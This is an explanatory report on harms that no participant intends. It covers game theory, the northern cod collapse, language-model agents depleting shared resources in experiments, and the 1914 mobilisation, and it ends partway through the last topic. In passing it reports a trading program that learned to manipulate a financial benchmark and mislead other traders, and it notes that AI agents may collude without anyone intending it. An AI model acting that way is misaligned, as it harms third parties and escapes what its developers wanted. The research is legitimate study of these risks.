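# Harms that no participant intends: coordination failures between agents and harmful parts within an agent

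## Harms that no participant intended: basic ideas

A group of people, firms, states or computer programs can bring about an outcome that none of them intended and all of them would have preferred to avoid. Economists and game theorists have long studied such outcomes, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took them up as programs began to trade, negotiate and write software alongside one another. Biologists and computer scientists know of a related problem inside a single organism or program, where one part grows or spreads at the expense of the whole. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game about two caps introduces most of it.

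### A prisoner's dilemma with two caps

Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, and neither can bind the other with a promise. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), where the values are letters. Suppose that each player values the cap they own at $10 and the other cap at $30. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

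| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | $30, $30 | $0, $40 |
| Bill keeps | $40, $0 | $10, $10 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets $30 by giving too and $40 by keeping, because he then has both caps. If Rose keeps, Bill gets nothing by giving and $10 by keeping. Keeping is worth $10 more to him either way, so he doesn't need to predict what Rose will do. Rose faces the same payoffs, so both keep, and each ends up with $10 instead of the $30 they would each have had if both had given.

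Bill and Rose are agents, which means they choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A firm, a state or a program can also be an agent. The dollar figures are payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes by whatever the agent cares about. Agents need not be selfish, although most people tell the story about selfish ones. If Bill wanted the caps for one charity's auction and Rose wanted them for another's, the table would look the same and both charities would lose out.

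Keeping both caps at home is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. In each of the other three outcomes, any player who gives away a cap would gain $10 by keeping it.

The exchange, at $30 each, is a feasible better outcome, meaning one open to the group that would leave every participant, or those harmed, better off without changing the rules of the situation. "Feasible" describes what Bill and Rose can do together. Neither can reach the outcome alone, and some theorists think this makes the whole puzzle misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore for the objection that, since cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, the problem of how to reach it has no solution. They have a point, at least about advice, because telling Bill to think harder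 won't help when he has already thought correctly. But a better outcome can exist even when nothing could have held people to it.

Bill leaves out an externality when he calculates his gain. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who takes it. Bill gains $10 by keeping his cap, but this leaves Rose $30 worse off than if he had given it, whatever she does. Similarly, when many boats share one fishery, each boat keeps all of its extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage.

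### Why people sometimes escape it

The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The game is slightly older. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row to see whether they would settle into the Nash equilibrium, and they did not. Nash read a draft of the write-up and replied that the result did not show what rational people would do in a single game, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game.

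His reply also contained a strategy that works when nobody knows which round is the last: cooperate until the other player defects, then never cooperate again. Suppose Rose plays this way with a fresh pair of caps each round, and there is always a chance *q* of another round. Bill can then expect 30/(1 − *q*) dollars from giving every time. Keeping gets him $40 once and $10 a round after that, for an expected total of 40 + 10*q*/(1 − *q*). Giving is at least as good whenever *q* is one third or more. A fairly modest chance of meeting again can therefore sustain mutual giving, if each can see what the other did and both expect the punishment to follow. Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, because both players always keeping is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

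A more contested argument for giving appeals to similarity. Suppose Bill believes that Rose thinks much as he does, so that with probability *p* she makes the same choice as he does. Giving then has an expected value of 30*p* dollars and keeping has an expected value of 40 − 30*p* dollars, so giving is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. The objection is that Bill's choice does not cause Rose's, so whatever she is going to do, he is $10 better off keeping. Philosophers have argued about this for decades and still disagree.

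Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI agents may often meet others very like themselves, such as agents that run on the same chatbot. Correlated choice, the tendency of similar agents to make the same choice in the same situation without communicating, is therefore a practical issue for them as well as a philosophical one. It can also do harm, because a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake at about the same time.

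### The stag hunt, where nobody is tempted

In the cap game each player has something to gain by letting the other down. Take that away and the pair can still end up in the worse place. Two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them, or each can hunt hare alone. With the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
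| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters prefer sharing a stag to any other outcome, and a hunter who leaves to catch hares while the other hunts stag does worse, so hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium. Hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets nothing. Both hunters are worse off in this second equilibrium, but they can remain in it indefinitely.

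Doubt keeps them hunting hare. The expected value of hunting stag is 4 times the probability that the partner shows up, while hare is worth 3 for certain, so a hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of the partner before stag is the better bet. At even odds stag is worth only 2, which is why game theorists call the hare outcome "risk-dominant". The doubt gets much worse as the number of hunters grows. If ten hunters must all turn up, and each gives every other hunter an independent 50% chance of coming, the probability that the other nine come is 1 in 512.

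In the hunting game, a believable assurance is enough, because each hunter wants to come once convinced that the other will. In the cap game, the same assurance does nothing, since Bill still gains $10 by keeping his cap after Rose has convinced him that she will give hers. A diplomat or an engineer who mistakes one game for the other will choose the wrong remedy. The games can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both an observer sees only two parties failing to do what would have suited them.

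### What "unintended" can mean

Unintended results can be good. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of Adam Smith's invisible hand, which leads a person who seeks only his own gain to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". This report is about harms, which people call "unintended" in at least four distinct senses.

Sometimes nobody foresaw the harm, which matters in law as well as in ordinary blame. Hammond and colleagues note that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended a harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable. There is little case law yet on what a developer should expect.

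More often, perhaps, someone foresaw the harm but did not want it. Bill knows from the table that he and Rose are about to end up with $10 each. He would much prefer the exchange, but he keeps his cap anyway. A person can publicly and sincerely predict a disaster and still contribute to it without having it as a goal.

A program can choose a harmful act that no human wanted, a case that older writing on the subject had less need to consider. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Shearer and others (2023), who trained a program to maximise its trading profit. It learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders rely on, and so misled them about the state of the market. It's awkward to say that the program "intended" to mislead anyone, but just as awkward to call the manipulation an accident, because the training had rewarded it.

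Sometimes one participant wants the harm and presents it as something nobody intended. A government that wants a war can claim that events forced it to fight, and a firm that wants high prices can blame its software.

In this report, an unintended harm is a harmful outcome that no participant had as a goal, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A harm that a program chose counts if it was a means to some other goal or a by-product of it, as with the trading program. A harm that someone secretly aimed for does not count, but it looks unintended if the aim is disguised well. For some of the cases, historians, regulators or engineers still disagree about whether somebody wanted the result. The report includes those cases and notes the disagreement.

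### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and several dozen colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. The three resulting kinds of failure apply to people and firms about as well as to programs.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained a second copy on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two competent drivers with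 the same goal can block an ambulance, but not how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately gave the drivers conflicting rules.

Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to reach an outcome that all would prefer. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover war and lawsuits but also any outcome between agents with partly different goals that falls short of the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. By that standard Bill and Rose are in conflict, even though they don't quarrel. Oddly, so are the two hare hunters, because their payoffs differ in some cells of the payoff table. But Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also arise where interests overlap heavily without being the same, and that label seems to fit the stag hunt better.

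Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that those responsible for the agents did not want. The robbers in Tucker's story would be colluding if they both stayed silent. That outcome is better for the pair, and the prosecutor separates them to prevent it. A feasible outcome that is better for the participants can be worse for everyone else, which is why the definition above includes "those harmed" as well as the participants. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems can collude even when no developer intended it, because they may learn that colluding benefits them.

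Progress in AI may not affect all these failures in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving. Making each agent obedient is not enough to prevent these failures. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. If Bill and Rose each have a perfectly aligned agent and the agents play the cap game once, both caps stay where they are unless the agents reason from their similarity to one another.

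Alongside the three failures, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, so that a buyer who can't trust the seller of a used car walks away even from a good one.
- Network effects: a small change in one member or one link alters the whole network, and errors pile up along it. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles over and over, its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
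- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of developers and users, keep some behaviours and discard others, and what survives may be aggressive or deceptive.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter a feedback loop, a chain in which each agent's reaction strengthens the signal to which the others react.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss gains they could have shared, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
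- Emergent agency: a group shows abilities or goals that no member has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could.
- Multi-agent security: many agents together open up attacks that one agent could not carry out, and give attackers more places to strike.

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that its items exclude one another. A quarrel might start because one side knows something the other doesn't, escalate through a feedback loop, and drag on because neither side trusts the other's offer to stop. The evidence for the items is also uneven. Hammond and colleagues had no case study for emergent agency and called their discussion of it speculative. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the summary published with the study in February 2025, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

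### Parts that work against the whole

The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested in 1991 that a prisoner's dilemma can also take place inside one person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hungry person can buy chocolate gelato, orange sherbet, a granola bar or nothing. The person's health-conscious side ranks the granola bar first, then sherbet, then nothing, then gelato. The taste-conscious side ranks gelato first, then sherbet, then nothing, then the granola bar. Each side can insist on its favourite or accept a compromise. If only one side insists, it gets its favourite; if both accept a compromise, the person buys sherbet; if both insist, the person buys nothing. Insisting is better for each side whatever the other does, so both insist and the person goes hungry, although both sides would prefer sherbet.

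Kavka called these sides "subagents", and it's an open question how literally to take them. In genes, cells and computer programs, a part can work against the whole without bargaining or anything like a motive. This requires only selection, a process that keeps and copies some variants more than others, whatever they do to the whole. Suppose one variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per round than the rest. After about 48 rounds, it makes up half. That calculation doesn't include damage to the larger body, which slows the variant down only if it reduces the variant's own copying or if something removes damaged bodies.

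Training a program can have a similar effect. The training procedure strengthens any part that raised the score, even if that part does something the programmers didn't intend. Such a part might be a rule that is credited for work other rules did, or a learned optimiser, which is a trained part that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective.

A subagent is a part of a larger agent that selects actions or spreads according to its own criterion. A gene's "criterion" is only whatever increases the number of its copies. Hammond and colleagues, writing about groups, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only when doing so helps to predict it. The same restraint suits parts, so there is no reason to call a part a subagent if describing what it is "for" doesn't help us predict anything that a plain mechanical description wouldn't.

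Programmers often use "subagent" to mean a helper program that a language-model agent gives part of its work to. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. This report calls such a helper a *delegated subagent*. Somebody or something gave it a task, so there is an instruction that can be looked up and withdrawn. The instruction may still lose or change its meaning as it passes down a chain of helpers, but that is a failure between agents, usually miscoordination. A part that emerged through selection or training came with no instruction, and the people responsible may not know that it exists. The two can overlap, since a delegated subagent is itself a trained program and could contain a part that nobody asked for.

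### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every case that follows, from a fishery to a cancer cell. The first is what each participant aimed at. Where a record exists of what they wrote, said or did at the time, the answer has to come from that record, because everyone has a reason to deny the aim afterwards. For a gene or a piece of code, the answer comes from what selection or training favoured. The second question is what connected the participants' actions, so that harmless or sensible steps added up to harm. For Bill and Rose, the only connection was that each one's choice set the other's payoff, but it can also be a shared resource, a timetable, a market price or a common ancestor in training. The third is whether a better outcome was feasible and, if so, whether it was better for the participants or for the people they harmed. The fourth is what limited the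 harm, which might be a rule, a person with the authority to stop things, the prospect of meeting again, or only the fact that nothing was left to take.

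## Overuse of a shared resource: northern cod and language-model agents

Fish stocks, pastures and aquifers renew themselves at a limited rate, and the people who share one can use it up without any of them wanting to. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. It works like a prisoner's dilemma with many players and many rounds, except that the payoffs shrink along with the resource. The same can happen to man-made resources, such as a battery that several households share or the job queue that a group of AI coding agents flooded in a later case.

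### How a stock grows back

The standard model of an overused fishery dates from 1954 and combines the work of the biologist Milner Schaefer and the economist H. Scott Gordon. In Schaefer's half, a stock of size *S* grows each year by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *K* is the largest stock that the water can support and *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce. The stock adds few fish when it is small, because it has few parents, and when it is close to *K*, because there is little food or space to spare. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of *K*, at *rK*/4 a year. Users who take more than that every year will run the stock down, whatever its starting size.

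Suppose *K* is 100 and *r* is 0.4, which gives a maximum yield of 10. Four users begin with a stock of 50, and each takes 3 per round, or 12 in all:

| Round | Stock before | Regrowth | Catch | Stock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 9.9 | 12 | 41.8 |
| 7 | 37.1 | 9.3 | 12 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12 | 24.1 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

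For thirteen rounds every user gets the full 3. A user who judged the lake by their own catch would notice no decline until the round when it emptied. The stock falls by 2 in the first round and by more than 7 in the thirteenth, because a smaller stock grows back less. If each user had taken 2.5, the catch could have gone on forever, and by round 17 the group would have caught more fish in total.

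The timing of a cut matters as much as its size. If the users agree to take only 9 in total, a stock above about 34 recovers, while a smaller one keeps falling. This cut barely works after seven rounds, when the stock is 34.4, and fails after eight, when it is 31.4.

Gordon's half explains why people would take too much. Suppose a unit of fish sells for $100, a boat costs $60 a round to run, and each boat catches 2% of the stock. If anyone may fish, boats keep joining as long as a boat earns more than it costs. The fleet grows to fourteen, the stock settles at 30 units, and each boat catches 0.6 units, worth $60, so nobody makes a profit. A single owner of the fishery would stop at seven boats. The stock would settle at 65 units, and the seven boats would catch 9.1 units a round, more than the 8.4 that fourteen boats catch, for a profit of $490. The extra boats join anyway because the loss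 each one causes the others is an externality.

### Northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people had fished them for about five centuries. After the Second World War, fleets from the Soviet Union, Spain, Portugal and other countries arrived with factory trawlers, large ships that catch and freeze fish at sea for months. No government controlled more than a narrow strip of coastal water, so the fishery was close to Gordon's open fishery. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the latest official review of the stock. The spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) shrank from the early 1960s until the late 1970s, and catches fell too after the 1968 peak.

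In 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles, sent most of the foreign boats away and began to set a yearly quota. On paper that ended the open fishery, since one authority could now decide the total catch. The stock recovered through the 1980s, then fell very fast to a low in 1995. In July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the commercial fishery, and roughly 30,000 or more fishers and fish-plant workers lost their jobs, in towns where there was often no other work. By one common estimate the stock had fallen to about 1% of its historical size. No one involved seems to have wanted the cod gone. The trawler companies wanted large catches, the plants wanted fish to process, and the politicians wanted the plants to stay open.

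A serious objection to calling the cod collapse a tragedy of the commons is that Canada's scientists overestimated the stock. They based their estimates partly on how much fish commercial trawlers caught per hour. As the cod declined, the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals that trawlers with better equipment could still find, so catch rates stayed high. Quotas meant to remove about a fifth of the fish each year probably removed at least twice that share. A single owner of the whole fishery who relied on the same estimates would also have overfished, even without competitors.

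The objection seems right about the 1980s but wrong about the 1960s. Nobody had the power to limit the total catch in 1968, so even with better figures, each fleet would have had no reason to spare the stock. The errors were not the only problem later on, either. Inshore fishers complained of poor catches well before the closure. When the scientists corrected their estimate in 1989 and advised cutting the quota by about half, the government cut it by a little over a tenth. A deep cut would have immediately cost particular companies and towns a great deal, while the benefit would have come later and gone to everyone. This is a familiar commons problem, although by then it arose through lobbying instead of a race between boats to catch fish.

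The sea also changed. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimates that the natural death rate of adult cod rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. Natural causes alone would kill up to a third of the adults in a year at the lower rate and over nine-tenths at the higher. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. The estimate is uncertain because unreported catches are easy to mistake for natural deaths, though the model tries to correct for this. For most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed adult cod at a higher rate than natural causes did. Fishing had probably already left the stock with little capacity to withstand the cold years.

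Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. The commercial quota was 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The 2026 quota is about 7% of the 1968 catch. The spawning stock was an estimated 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 284,000 in 2022, which is in the "healthy" range according to the official review.

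Part of that improvement comes from scientists lowering the stock size that counts as healthy. According to the review, the stock's official status has therefore tended to improve by more than the weight of fish alone would justify. The scientists also dropped recent data from tagged fish, which conflicted with the surveys and catch reports for reasons they don't yet know. In their projections, the chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 is 21% with no fishing and 53% if removals reach twice the 2025 limit. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the new quota, pointing out that the government had opened the recreational fishery seven days a week only a month earlier.

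### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous with a 1968 essay of that name. He imagined a pasture open to all, where herders keep adding animals for the same reason that boats keep joining Gordon's fishery, until the pasture fails. Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would help, because those who listened would lose out to those who didn't. He wanted either private ownership or what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His main subject was human population growth. He used the pasture as an illustration and offered no study of how herders had behaved.

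In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals that their users had managed for centuries with places where the users had failed. The groups that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules that suited local conditions. Most people bound by the rules could help change them. Monitors who answered to the users checked what each person took, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had an easy way to settle disputes, and outside governments left them free to organise. Where the resource was large, local groups belonged to wider ones that handled problems too large for a single village.

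Hardin and Ostrom disagree less than people often suppose. Hardin's herders have no rules and cannot keep anyone out, a situation Ostrom's villagers had escaped. He later accepted that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that ruin is inevitable without a private owner or a strong state, but it doesn't show how often groups succeed, because she looked for long-lived cases, and many of these were small places where families expected to remain neighbours.

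Newfoundland had a local arrangement of this kind. Around 1983, the fishers of Petty Harbour, a village near St. John's, set up a protected fishing zone and a cooperative to run their own trade. They could make rules for one another, but they had no say over the offshore trawlers fishing the same cod. They lacked the last condition on Ostrom's list, a wider body that would have bound the trawlers as well.

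### Four agents and one energy reserve

Researchers have now put language-model agents in the same position. The simplest of these experiments left out nearly everything Ostrom thought mattered. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model act as small electricity users who both produce and consume power. Each agent had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so even after storing its whole surplus it was 2.75 kWh short. To cover the group's 11 kWh shortfall, the agents could draw on a shared reserve, and each could switch off up to 3 kWh of its own less urgent demand. If the reserve ran out, they had to buy expensive power from the grid.

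The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled according to Schaefer's formula for fish stocks. The researchers kept demand fixed and changed only the refill rate, so the reserve could regain at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running throughout the run. They also warned each agent that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including that agent, but did not ask any agent to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

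All three model families kept the reserve close to or above half full when peak replacement matched or exceeded demand, but overdrew it when peak replacement fell short. At the scarcest setting, requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times peak replacement, and the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs. That average is close to the 1.2 times (11 divided by 9.17) that four agents would request if each asked for its whole shortfall. The family averages ranged from 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini to 1.48 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but overall the agents may not have requested more than they needed. Each family had to buy more than 93% of its grid power later, in rounds 13 to 24.

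They could have reached a better outcome with little sacrifice. Covering the missing 1.83 kWh a round would have taken less than half a kWh from each of them, out of the 3 kWh that each could switch off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this more carefully by computing how a single planner would run the reserve for the good of all four. They also computed a selfish benchmark, an approximate Nash equilibrium among users who each consider only their own electricity.

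Both calculations depend on a discount factor, the weight that a user gives to each round relative to the one before it. At a factor of 0.95, electricity ten rounds from now counts for about 60% as much as electricity today. At 0.90 it counts for about 35%. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level at which the reserve refills fastest, so that 0 means no shortfall and 1 means an empty reserve throughout:

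| | Demand 10% above peak replacement | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish users, factor 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Selfish users, factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Single planner, either factor | 0 | 0 |

In Gordon's fishery and on Hardin's pasture, self-interest is enough to cause the ruin, and only a change in what each user gains will prevent it. In the energy experiment, however, selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 gave later rounds enough weight to preserve the reserve. The agents behaved more like selfish users with a factor between 0.90 and 0.92. This suggests that impatience caused the depletion, and that the instruction to look after oneself was not enough to cause it alone.

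Impatience alone was not enough to deplete the reserve either. A planner with the lower factor of 0.90 still preserved it, because it counted the effect of each withdrawal on all four users. Depletion in the benchmark required users who were both impatient and acting separately. Two remedies therefore seem possible, making the agents look further ahead or giving them a way to act as a group, but the experiment tested neither fully. When the researchers reran the scarcest setting with the models set to reason at greater length, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

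The benchmark assumes that using grid power is exactly twice as bad as switching something off, a ratio the agents never saw. It considers only users who keep to the same proportions every round, and it assumes that the game never ends. An agent that expected the run to stop soon would have had good reason to use up the reserve, although that fits poorly with how early the overdrawing began. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models have an internal discount factor. Poor planning, or a failure to understand how the reserve refills, could produce the same pattern.

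### GovSim, where the agents can talk

In an earlier experiment, agents could talk and see what everyone had taken, unlike the energy users. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see one another's, then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish stock collapses. The agents can each catch ten tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute.

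A group "survived" if its resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never survived, and several emptied the lake in the first month. Their agents caught 20 tons each, but would have caught 120 tons each over the year if they had fished sustainably.

Talking helped the agents limit overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations from the better groups. But cooperation was fragile, and a single newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

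At the time, the failures seemed to come largely from poor arithmetic. Models that could pick a sustainable catch in a separate test also lasted longer in the simulation, and the test scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Survival increased by four months on average when one sentence was added to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink.

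Results from newer models have weakened that explanation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in a related game in which some agents had power over others. Several, including o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, scored almost perfectly on some of the arithmetic questions but still ran the resource down early. Calculating the sustainable catch does little to help an agent that predicts the others will exceed it.

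An experiment in which agents could not communicate shows how that expectation can do harm. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim on a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With ordinary agents, the resource lasted for an average of 26.5% of the twelve rounds, or about three rounds. When agents first had to predict what the others would do, it lasted only slightly longer, at 32.2%. The researchers' explanation is that each agent foresaw heavy fishing and took this as a reason to fish first. The average rose to 85.2% with a different prompt, which asked each agent to work out from the situation and its own public label whether the group had to split the resource, and then to take only its own share. All five agents were copies of one model, so they tended to arrive at the same division, and this correlation helped them once the prompt had directed their attention to the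 shares.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) came closest to supplying Ostrom's conditions. Five agents could propose and vote on laws, written as short computer programs, that then applied to the group. The laws could cap catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. Each agent needed seven fish a round to survive. With plenty of fish and no lawmaking, 72.5% of groups across eight newer models reached round 12, and 52.5% did so without any agent starving. The 2024 survival rate, averaged over all thirteen models, was only about 13%. The newer models are probably better at avoiding collapse, but the rules differ, and the 2024 figure includes the pasture and the river, which were harder than the lake.

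Lawmaking raised the share of groups in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but Rehm made enough comparisons that the gain could be due to chance. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed five agents, the share was 5% with or without laws. None of the experiments used the most capable models available by the autumn of 2026, so stronger agents might do better, though the scarce settings are hard for anyone. These agents also had only twelve rounds to adjust their rules, whereas Ostrom's villagers had generations.

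In the harshest version, the lake could support a catch of 28 fish a round, enough for exactly four agents. No way of fishing was better for all five, so the group had to choose between losing one member and risking everyone. The agents drafted many laws to expel a member but voted almost all of them down. On average, fewer than one of the five agents survived. Rehm then gave some groups a treasury of 100 fish before the start, which they could distribute only by passing a law. Proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and all five agents survived in ten of the forty runs.

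## Mobilisation in July 1914

The crisis of summer 1914 became the First World War in a little over five weeks, partly because governments feared what would happen if a rival got its army ready first. Mobilisation meant calling up the reservists who made up much of a continental army and sending them by rail to the frontier. Each government could describe this as a precaution. Historians still argue about whether these precautions led to a war that none of the powers wanted, or whether some of them had chosen it.

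### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary's leaders blamed Serbia and wanted a war that would end Serbian influence on the empire's Slavs. Russia might protect Serbia, so they first asked Germany for help. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised support even if Russia intervened. They hoped Russia would back down but knew it might not.

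On 23 July Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that their drafters expected Serbia to refuse. Serbia mobilised on 25 July and accepted most of the demands, but would not let Austrian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil. Austria then called up part of its army, against Serbia alone. Russian ministers believed that another retreat would ruin their position in the Balkans, and they began secret preparations on the night of 25 July. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July and was shelling Belgrade by the next day.

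Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser and allowed only partial mobilisation against Austria. His generals objected that this would disrupt a general mobilisation if Germany entered the war. He gave way on the afternoon of 30 July and ordered general mobilisation. Germany, which wanted Russia to appear the aggressor, waited for confirmation of the order before giving Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, then declared war on 1 August.

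Germany's war plan sent most of its army against France first, through Belgium. Although the quarrel was about Serbia, Germany therefore demanded passage from Belgium on 2 August, declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. France wanted to keep its Russian ally and win British help, so it held its troops about ten kilometres back from the border. Most British ministers had hoped to stay out of the war. The invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839, and fear that Germany would control the continent changed enough minds, and Britain declared war on the night of 4 August.

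| | Earlier steps | General mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | | 25 July |
| Austria-Hungary | 25 July, against Serbia only | 31 July |
| Russia | 25–26 July, in secret; 29 July, against Austria only | 30 July |
| France | 25–30 July, partly in secret | 1 August |
| Germany | 31 July, "danger of war" declared | 1 August |
| Britain | 26 July, fleet kept together | fleet 1–2 August, army 4 August |

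### How fear alone can start a war

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours, but the strong navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also seize German colonies and trade. Each country could feel threatened even if neither wanted anything the other had.

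In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

The same problem for two armies might look like this, with the row player's payoff first:

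| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Strike | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 4*p*, and striking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so waiting is at least as good only if *p* is one half or more. If *p* is 0.4, waiting is worth 1.6 and striking 1.8. Two governments that both rank peace above every kind of war will still fight if each believes *p* is below one half, and each will end up with 1 instead of 4.

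Schelling asked whether such fears would feed on one another. He found that, between players who calculate, the danger either stays where it was or jumps to certain war, rather than growing a little with every round of "he thinks that I think". Suppose everyone knows that one side has a 20% chance of attacking through error or madness. The other side is still 80% sure of peace, so it waits, and there is no reason for further alarm. If the chance is 60%, the other side strikes for certain, and the first side, expecting this, does too.

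Gradual escalation needs something else, such as fear that affects behaviour. If fright makes the man more likely to shoot, and seeing this frightens the burglar more, the risk can rise step by step. Schelling showed that warning systems can have the same effect without any panic. A government that fears attack may reasonably respond to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival more to fear. In 1914 the evidence was largely rumours, intercepted messages and reports of trains.

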